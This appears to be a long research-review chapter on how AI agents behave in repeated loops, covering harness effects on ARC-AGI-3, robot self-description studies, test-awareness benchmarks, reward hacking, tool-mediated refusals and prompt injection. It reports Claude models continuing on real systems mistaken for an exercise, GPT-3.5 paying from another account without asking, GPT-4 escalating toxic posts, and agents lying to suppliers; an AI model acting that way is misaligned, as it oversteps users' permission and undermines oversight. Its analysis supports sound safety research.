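The context policy alone can account for a large difference in scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

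The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. One of Astra's notes recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. If the model had worked out why a door opened but not written it down, it might have to work it out again.

The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context features. It preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long conversations. The model can therefore build on earlier work without first choosing what to put in its notes.

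| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, and even Astra's worst score with it was far above its best in the Standard harness. Its runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens, as one would expect if the model no longer had to repeat its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize uses single runs, not averages, so small differences within a column are unreliable.

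Most models in Anthropic's robot-arm tests lost little performance when the harness removed old turns. Removing them may do more harm in an ARC-AGI-3 game, because a picture of the game may not show the rules that the player has discovered.

The Provider Adapter doesn't supply a strategy for any particular game. A harness that does supply one can produce a misleading score. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the credit for the high score belongs to the people who built the harness.

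### What to credit to the model

The clearest way to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness is to swap harnesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Astra in Claude Code and Fable 5.1 in Codex on 34 of their tasks. They measured how strongly working time followed the requested time, where 1 means that doubling the requested time doubles the working time and 0 means that it has no effect. Astra scored 0.92 in Codex and 0.78 in Claude Code, while Fable scored 0.23 in Codex and 0.07 in Claude Code. Astra's tendency to follow the requested time can therefore be credited largely to the model.

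Astra's precision can't be attributed to the model alone, because the share of its runs that ended within 5 per cent of the requested time fell from 61 per cent in Codex to 27 per cent in Claude Code. The exchanged versions also reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, which may have added some of the delay.

By the same reasoning, the improvement that TicToc reports after training can be attributed to the models, because the kind of input they received stayed the same. The smart-home score of 45.08 measures Opus 5 and Factory Droid together. It doesn't show that Opus 5 can't run a simulated home, since the model scored over 90 in two other harnesses. Likewise, Astra can solve the games when OpenAI's software preserves its earlier reasoning, as its score of 99.9 per cent shows, but it scored 62.7 per cent when it had to rely on its own notes.

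Most of the robot and shop tests ran each model in only one harness. They can show that one model did better than another under those conditions, but when nearly all the models fail, the harness may be part of the reason. Nearly all of them failed the office task, for example, where Grok 4 left before anyone had taken the butter.

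## What a model in a loop says about its body and surroundings

The model steering Andon Labs' office robot began avoiding stairs only after its prompt mentioned wheels. A model might instead infer what body it has from the robot's readings. Researchers have tested this by asking a model to describe itself, but its answers are easy to over-interpret.

Suppose the model running a delivery robot outputs "I have wheels." The statement is correct, but so is a sticker on the robot that reads "wheeled", and the sticker doesn't guide the robot or feel anything. The model may also have a representation that guides action, meaning information inside the model or in its notes that changes what it does. It would then keep the robot away from stairs even if nobody had mentioned wheels. Whether being this system feels like anything is a separate question, because a model could steer the robot well without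 feeling anything.

The studies below mostly measure statements, and a few also measure action. None of them can detect experience.

### A robot asked what it is

In *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to the Mecabot Pro, a four-wheeled research robot. The model's only task was to describe itself. Separate navigation software drove the robot, and the model's output did not affect the route.

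The status updates gave the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, and a camera picture. The researchers withheld the robot's name and hardware details, and replaced technical terms with plain ones, so the laser scanner's readings became "proximity to obstacles". On each turn, the model estimated its size, how it moved, what type of individual it was and what surrounded it. It also received a summary of its earlier estimates, which served as its memory.

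The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash again to score the answers from 0 to 5, giving it written criteria and the correct answers. A different model or a panel of people would have been a more independent judge. The researchers sometimes read the answers generously too. They present "Slight positional adjustments to maintain balance" as a sound description of the robot's motion, although a robot on four wheels doesn't have to balance.

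The model's answers about what type of individual it was scored an average of 3.27 over 657 turns. Its first answer, "static sensing unit", scored 0. Scores soon settled at around 4, for answers that described a mobile indoor robot but did not identify it as the Mecabot Pro. The researchers then removed one input at a time.

| Input removed | Type of individual | Movement | Size | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
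| None | 3.27 | 3.37 | 3.14 | 2.59 |
| Memory | 2.04 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 2.50 |
| Camera | 1.66 | 3.04 | 3.59 | not scored |
| Position, orientation and speed | 3.78 | 3.19 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| Acceleration | 3.59 | 2.93 | 3.99 | 2.56 |
| Obstacle distances | 2.84 | 2.78 | 3.96 | 2.64 |

Losing the camera hurt the model's ability to identify itself the most. When it had no camera, the model routinely described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. Without memory, each answer depended on a single set of readings, and scores swung between 0 and 5. Memory made the answers steadier, but it can also make wrong answers persist, as false goals did when Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon.

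Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that the full set of inputs outperformed every reduced version. Their averages support this only for movement. The model identified itself better when they removed either the position data or the acceleration data, and it estimated its size better whichever input they removed. The 657 outputs also come from one short drive, and each drew on a summary of the earlier ones, so they amount to far fewer than 657 independent tests.

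The researchers also used structural equation modelling, which fits a diagram of assumed influences to data, and concluded that the model must identify itself before it can interpret its movement. A good fit can't establish that order, because a diagram with some arrows reversed may fit the same scores equally well.

### Whether the prompt gave the answer away

*Embodied Artificial Cognition* (Dellibarda Varela, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, prints the prompt in full. The prompt introduces the model as "a new existing being in a dynamic environment" and gives it the goal of finding out what it is, without using the word "robot". The sample answer describes a flying blue whale so that copying would be obvious.

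The list of inputs is still a strong hint. It includes a position in metres, an orientation as a quaternion (four numbers that describe a rotation, common in robotics), distances to obstacles all around, and a camera on top of "your physical structure". The prompt later describes the model as "an autonomous entity". Few things other than robots produce such a list, so a careful reader could guess "some sort of robot" before seeing any readings. The model also has to guess, because the prompt doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer.

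The wrong answers, a static sensing unit and an inspection drone, are both machines, but neither rolls along the floor. So the hint in the prompt probably gave the model the idea of a machine with sensors, and the pictures and earlier estimates then narrowed it to a robot on the ground. A simple control would be to keep the prompt and send readings from a person carrying the same sensors, or no readings at all. If the model still answered "mobile robot", that would suggest the readings contributed little to its original answer.

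The whale gave away something else. Its dimensions are roughly those of the robot.

| | Height | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mecabot Pro | 0.23 m | 0.54 m | 0.58 m |
| Whale in the sample answer | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 0.45 m |
| Model's average estimate | 0.34 m | 0.24 m | 0.34 m |

Copying the whale's size every time would have been more accurate on all three measurements than the model's average estimates. The paper may have swapped two of the averages, because the prompt asks for height first and the paper lists length first, but even then the whale's size would be closer on two of the three. The size estimates are therefore no evidence that the model worked out its dimensions from the sensors.

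### Agents told to do what they want

The prompt required the Mecabot's model to describe itself. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what models write about when they have no task. He ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a final response. The harness then immediately started the next cycle, with that response as its input and the full history still in the context.

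The model could keep notes in a database across cycles and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It had no tool for running code. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | o3 designed a search method based on ant trails, wrote code for it and found four bugs by reading it through |
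| Experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Gemini predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong |
| Philosophy about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Opus 4.1 decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship |

The model made itself the subject in 11 of the 18 runs. The setup encourages this behavior, though Szeider calls it spontaneous. The prompt includes the statement "You exist in cycles" and describes each final response as a private note to the model's next cycle. It also requires all activity to originate from the model. The harness passes each response through a template for reflection and planning. The model has no web pages to read or programs to run, so almost all the new material it receives is its own notes and the operator's replies.

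When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Opus 4.1 asked about its interaction with the operator in terms of game theory, and the operator replied that it was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal". The model then wrote about how an ending creates meaning.

The prompt can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5 and o3 received the same one and worked on projects in all six runs. Differences in training probably explain much of the variation between models. But each model had only three runs, and Szeider set the models' randomness low, which makes repeated runs more alike, though Grok 4 still produced all three patterns with its randomness at zero. It would be useful to run the same loop without the lines about cycles and private notes, and with a browser or a game among the tools. If Opus 4.1 still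 wrote philosophy about itself, the habit would look less like a response to the setup.

Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing and makes no claim that the models are self-aware. He also notes that no model asked for more abilities or complained about its limits, unlike the restless machines in stories.

### Telling tests from real use

A model's surroundings include the reason somebody is running it, and the shop agents already showed some signs of recognising a simulation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts (records of conversations or agent runs), 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because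 those that worked well for one could work badly for another.

The score for a transcript is the share of answers that label it a test, so four out of five gives 0.8. The main result, known as AUROC, compares these scores across pairs of transcripts:

AUROC = chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one

Ties count as half, guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested from each company did best.

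These figures cover both chats and agent runs, with agent runs making up 243 of the 746 transcripts. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, on which the best model scored 0.95 on agent transcripts and 0.83 overall. The two studies used different sets of transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

Style accounts for some of the result. In a separate comparison, six models judged how closely real coding sessions from all six resembled real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. Which model produced a session explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, even though all the sessions were real.

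The wording of the question also affects the answer. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5 per cent of the transcripts from two sets of work tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but over 89 per cent of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Both answers can be reasonable, since a task may be useful work that somebody has put into a test, so "the model knows it is in a test" is too simple a description of what it can report.

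Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models recognise by themselves, because their question draws attention to the possibility of a test. An ordinary status-update loop includes no such question. They also cite experiments in which researchers altered internal values associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments are better evidence than any questionnaire answer that an internal representation of being tested guides models' actions.

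### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real surroundings for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. For most of each run, they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

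The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued anyway, in two runs because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the systems might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

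Opus 4.7 therefore made a correct statement about its surroundings but did not act on it, whereas the unreleased model acted on its conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models are generally better at this. They do show how much more weight a model can give to a false sentence in its prompt than to later evidence. An ability to recognise tests wouldn't have helped, because the models needed to recognise that they were no longer in one.

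### A character or a self-model

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and his co-authors proposed describing a chat model's output as role play. In their account, the model continues the text as some suitable character would, and "I" refers to that character. The character can be a helpful assistant, a robot having a breakdown at its charger or a shopkeeper who promises to wear a blazer. The model can produce any of these characters without a settled view of what it is.

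The best evidence for this reading comes from the end of Szeider's experiment. After the tenth cycle, he asked the model to honestly rate its experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as mature human consciousness). He also swapped in each of the other models before asking, so that each rated itself with another model's history in its context. The table gives averages over three histories.

| Model answering | After its own histories | After GPT-5's histories | After Claude Sonnet 4's histories |
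|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

Grok 4's rating went from no experience to nearly the top of the scale when only its input changed. An answer that depends this much on the preceding text is a poor measure of anything lasting inside the model. But the model matters too. Whichever model's histories they were given, GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 and Sonnet 4 never averaged below 5.0. Training seems to give each model a usual character, which the history can alter.

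On the other, functional reading, a system has a minimal self-model if it keeps a stable record of its own body and position, corrects it from new sensor data and uses it to act, whether or not it has any experience. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues argue for something like this. They define the minimal self by body ownership and a sense of agency, and say their system shows its early stages. Their best evidence is the model's steady self-description, which depended on memory. But the model never chose a movement, so the experiment could not test agency or show that the description guided anything. The compass heading in Anthropic's robot tests did guide action, but the model got it from the harness instead of working it out.

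A mirror test provides stronger evidence. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated room with coloured cubes and an unlabelled mirror. Each model had a first-person view from a body whose colour it could not see directly, and had to go to the cube of that colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 90.5 per cent of runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71.4 per cent. The smaller Gemma4 26B looked in the mirror every time but chose correctly in only 57.1 per cent of runs, and Ministral 3 14B did so in 9.5 per cent. The margins of error imply about 21 runs per model, so only the large gaps are reliable.

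Unlike the Mecabot study, this test required the model to find a fact about its body and act on it. In 62 per cent of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for itself before the mirror came into view, although it could have answered "unknown". The same model could later choose the right cube, which supports the self-model reading. Its unfounded early guesses are what one would expect from a character who is supposed to have an answer.

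An experiment can separate the readings only if the role and the body lead to different choices. Ziliotto and colleagues included a version with a false statement about the body's colour, and another without the mirror, where success should fall to chance. They report that models often gave coherent first-person explanations even when the mirror was missing or the statement was misleading. That is a reason not to trust the explanations, and the choice of cube is more informative. If the model follows the false statement despite a clear reflection, the role-play reading explains its choice better. If it corrects the statement and goes to the right cube, it is tracking at least that one fact about its body.

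A longer test could use the delivery robot. The standing instructions would describe a robot with legs, but the pictures and readings would come from one on wheels, and the route would include a staircase. Nobody would ask the model about its body during the run. Halfway through, the harness would replace the model's notes with those of a legged robot. A self-model tied to the readings should keep the robot off the stairs before and after the swap, while a character taken from the text should start to climb. One success wouldn't rule out role play, since a model can play a robot that trusts its sensors. But if the model kept correcting false descriptions across many bodies, the role-play explanation would no longer make different predictions from a minimal self-model. The model might also avoid the stairs throughout and still describe its legs when asked at the end. Its route would then be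 better evidence of what it tracks than its answer.

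## Single replies compared with repeated action

Most tests of language models score a single reply, which can be a poor guide to how a model behaves over hundreds of turns in a status-update loop. Several studies have tested the same models in both settings while changing as little else as possible.

### Posts revised for engagement

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) reprints a 2024 study in which a model repeatedly revised its own work. GPT-4 turned a news headline into an engaging Twitter post in the style of a particular news organisation. In each later round, the harness gave it the best post so far, with an instruction to write a more engaging one. GPT-3.5 simulated the audience by choosing between the old post and the new one, and the winner went into the next prompt. The model, headline and assigned style stayed the same throughout.

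One headline was about the fatal crowd crush in Itaewon, South Korea. GPT-4's first post gave the number of deaths and a hashtag calling for prayer. By the eighth round, it was writing about a "massacre" and demanding change. By the eleventh, it was blaming "FAULTY leadership" and warning readers that their own city could be next.

Across 100 headlines, the engagement ratings rose, and so did the toxicity scores from an automatic classifier. Average toxicity stayed low, at roughly 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test of single replies would have missed the increase, because it became statistically detectable only after several rounds.

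Pan calls this in-context reward hacking. If R measures the stated goal and S a harmful side effect, a run counts as an example when both have risen by the end:

R(start) < R(end) and S(start) < S(end)

During the run, the model's input text changes but its weights don't. The definition also doesn't require the pursuit of R to have caused the rise in S, and the Twitter experiment leaves some doubt about whether it did. Every prompt after the first included a request for a more engaging post than before, so the instructions themselves called for escalation. A useful control would be to request a clearer post each time and check whether toxicity still rose.

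Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced it but did not eliminate it. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones wrote posts that were more engaging and more toxic.

The same study also used failed actions as feedback. In one simulated task, GPT-3.5 had to send John $332 from an account that held too little money. It tried to add $1,000 to the account, but the bank details were invalid. It then listed the user's accounts and paid John from another one without asking the user. The model broke no rule until after the second error, so a test of its first action would have recorded safe behaviour. In runs with three errors, violations tended to become more severe after each error. GPT-4 simulated the tools and graded the violations, so these results depend heavily on its judgement.

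The study tested no model newer than Claude 3. Pan cites later incidents with Grok and Codex as real examples of harmful feedback loops, but these are not replications of the study. Andon Labs' simulated shops, where some models lied to suppliers while trying to increase a bank balance, are closer to a replication, but Andon Labs did not compare long runs with single replies.

### Errors over a hundred steps

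Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a task has 100 steps. If the steps are independent and the model can't repair a mistake, the chance of a flawless run is about 37 per cent:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, given an accuracy per step of p:

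H ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The table uses s = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Steps at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks tiny on a test of single replies, but it allows runs ten times as long.

The steps of a real loop are not independent, however, and errors can cluster. If a model misunderstands its task in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, its accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, but 99 per cent of its runs are flawless, instead of the 37 per cent expected if errors in a 100-step run were independent. A loop can also give the model a chance to repair a mistake, as when Inner Monologue's robot tried again after a failed grasp, but self-conditioning can make one mistake lead to more.

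Sinha and colleagues isolated repeated action with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, a model that receives them in that order should output 12 and then −18. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

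To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong, keeping the model, the task and the length of the history the same. They measured accuracy on turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy from length but still did worse after a history with errors.

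The office robot's docking trace lacked this kind of control. The control shows that wrong sums lead to more wrong sums, but not that one joke about a failed charger leads to another.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: training rewarded these models for succeeding at a task rather than for producing likely text, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to previous answers. Ignoring those answers is easy in this task, because all the earlier words are still in the input and a model can add up their numbers again. A shop agent that has already paid for the wrong order can't start over in the same way.

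Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking them to check their earlier answers had mixed results. Dropping old turns helped considerably, but this task needs only the latest total.

The researchers also kept the total number of additions fixed and split them into a few long turns or many short ones. No split worked best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few long turns or very many short ones. In a single reply, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six.

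It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning ruins practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 48 per cent of those from ALFWorld, 33 per cent from WebShop and 20 per cent from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The runs contained repeated mistakes, but nobody reran them with the mistakes removed. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and some current models have kept a simulated shop running steadily for a year.

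### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Long chats have a different weakness. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or in pieces, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per turn. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. A model that learns about the melting last may already have answered:

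60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the right answer is:

60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours

Average performance fell by 39 per cent when the models received the instructions one piece at a time. When they received the same pieces together in one list, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. Models given one piece at a time often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their first answers.

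The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the other models, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. This is consistent with the running-totals result because the experiments tested different things. Laban and Hayashi varied when the information arrived, whereas in the running-totals experiment the model had all the information it needed on every turn and only the errors in its history varied.

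Most status-update loops avoid part of this problem by stating the whole goal from the start. But repeating the goal may not be enough if old answers remain in the context. When the simulated user repeated all earlier pieces on every turn, GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and reports a method that considerably reduces it. If this explanation is right, 39 per cent is a poor estimate of the drop in a loop where no user is gradually explaining what they want.

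### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of this training examine the written reply. In a loop, it matters more whether the model sends the harness an action to carry out.

The best-matched comparison is in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight open models identically worded harmful requests in several settings. The first was ordinary chat. The next added a system prompt describing an agent, but no tools. In another, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in words. In the last, it was told to use them. The table gives refusal rates.

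| Model | Chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
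| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Calling the models agents had little effect on how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, and telling them to use the tools lowered it further. The researchers could still detect inside the models whether a request was harmful, but with tools present, the models refused only when the signal of harm was much stronger.

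The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting. They also measured the outcomes differently, using another model to judge chat replies but a program to look for tool calls.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools, five open models made an unsafe call for 10 to 52 per cent of them. These requests were less closely matched, because the researchers reworded them to mention the tools, and some involved role play. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every call it made was unsafe.

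A model can also refuse a request in writing and make the tool call in the same output. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6 per cent of the harmful tool calls in its tests came with a written refusal in the same turn. In a chat without tools, the refusal would have been enough to decline the request, but a harness that only looks for valid commands ignores it and executes the call.

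*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports similar contradictions in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its evidence is somewhat weaker because it scored the model's final message, written after all the tool calls. A model that looked up private records and then declined to reveal them would count as refusing in words while acting. That is still a failure, but the model may have reversed its decision rather than contradicted itself. Most of the scenarios also went beyond plain requests.

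A longer run gives the model more chances to refuse. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, refusal rates were markedly higher over whole tasks than at the first step, although several open models never refused. Testing only the first step would have underestimated refusal, but a model that refuses partway through a task may already have done some harm.

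There is weak evidence that the gap is narrowing. The two smallest falls in Rodríguez and colleagues' results were in fairly recent models, 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B and 20.4 for gpt-oss-20b. But Gemma-4-31B fell by 27.3 points, almost as much as the much older Llama-3.1-70B.

Changes to the prompt or the harness have had clearer effects. Gupta and colleagues tested models on requests each had refused in chat. Adding explicit safety rules to the system prompt reduced Gemma 3 27B's rate of unsafe calls from 25 to 3 per cent, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63 to 39 per cent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks in its basic setup. Both refused over 90 per cent of these tasks when the researchers added a separate safety check and made refusal an action the model could choose. Like the basic setup, the invented delivery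 robot has no command that lets the model decline a job.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, further training on written refusals sometimes reduced harmful tool calls, even though the training data contained no tools. The effect varied between models, and Llama-3.2-3B also began to avoid some harmless calls.

Fewer refusals don't always lead to more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on direct harmful requests, both by itself and inside DrugAgent, a harness for scientific work. With the harness, the refusal rate fell from 46.0 to 8.7 per cent, but the share of requests that produced a successful harmful answer was 2.7 per cent without the harness and 1.3 per cent with it. The study identified refusals by keyword, so it would miss replies that were merely useless. Measuring the action or the answer directly avoids this problem.

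### Instructions inside observations

Suppose the delivery robot's camera picks up a note on the door of room 214: "Please leave parcels at reception." The note is worded as an instruction, but the model doesn't know who wrote it. Ignoring the note would lose useful information, while obeying every note would let anyone who leaves one direct the robot. The model should treat the note as information that somebody wants parcels left at reception, and compare it with the goal it was given or ask the sender.

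Most of a loop's input comes from sensors, web pages, emails and other programs, which usually have no authority to change the goal. Chat roles don't reliably separate this material from a person's requests. The OpenClaw agents' confusion over who was speaking shows how much can depend on role labels.

Developers' published guidance takes the same approach. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for model behavior, gives no authority by default to instructions inside tool results. Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow those instructions directly but should take into account that the email contains them.

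Models differ widely in how much weight they give a tool's output. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this in a harmless setting, using questions that the available documents could not answer. It either told the model in its prompt to admit when it had no answer, or had the search tool return a refusal with an explanation. The table shows how often the models declined to answer.

| Models | Ordinary search tool | Advice in the prompt | Refusal from the tool |
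|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

The first group responded much more to the tool, and the second more to the prompt. The tool's message was relevant information about the search, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 nearly always answered anyway. Giving the prompt more weight is useful when a web page contains instructions from a stranger, but this test didn't involve hostile instructions, so it can't show which models would resist them.

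A designer can reduce the risk by labelling the source of each piece of text and limiting what the model can do after reading it. The separate safety check in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* also made models less likely to follow planted instructions. For actions the model must never take, a rule in the harness is safer than a sentence in the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira found that such rules reduced leaks of personal information in all six models they tested. The models attempted forbidden calls as often with the rules as without them, so the protection came from the harness blocking the calls.
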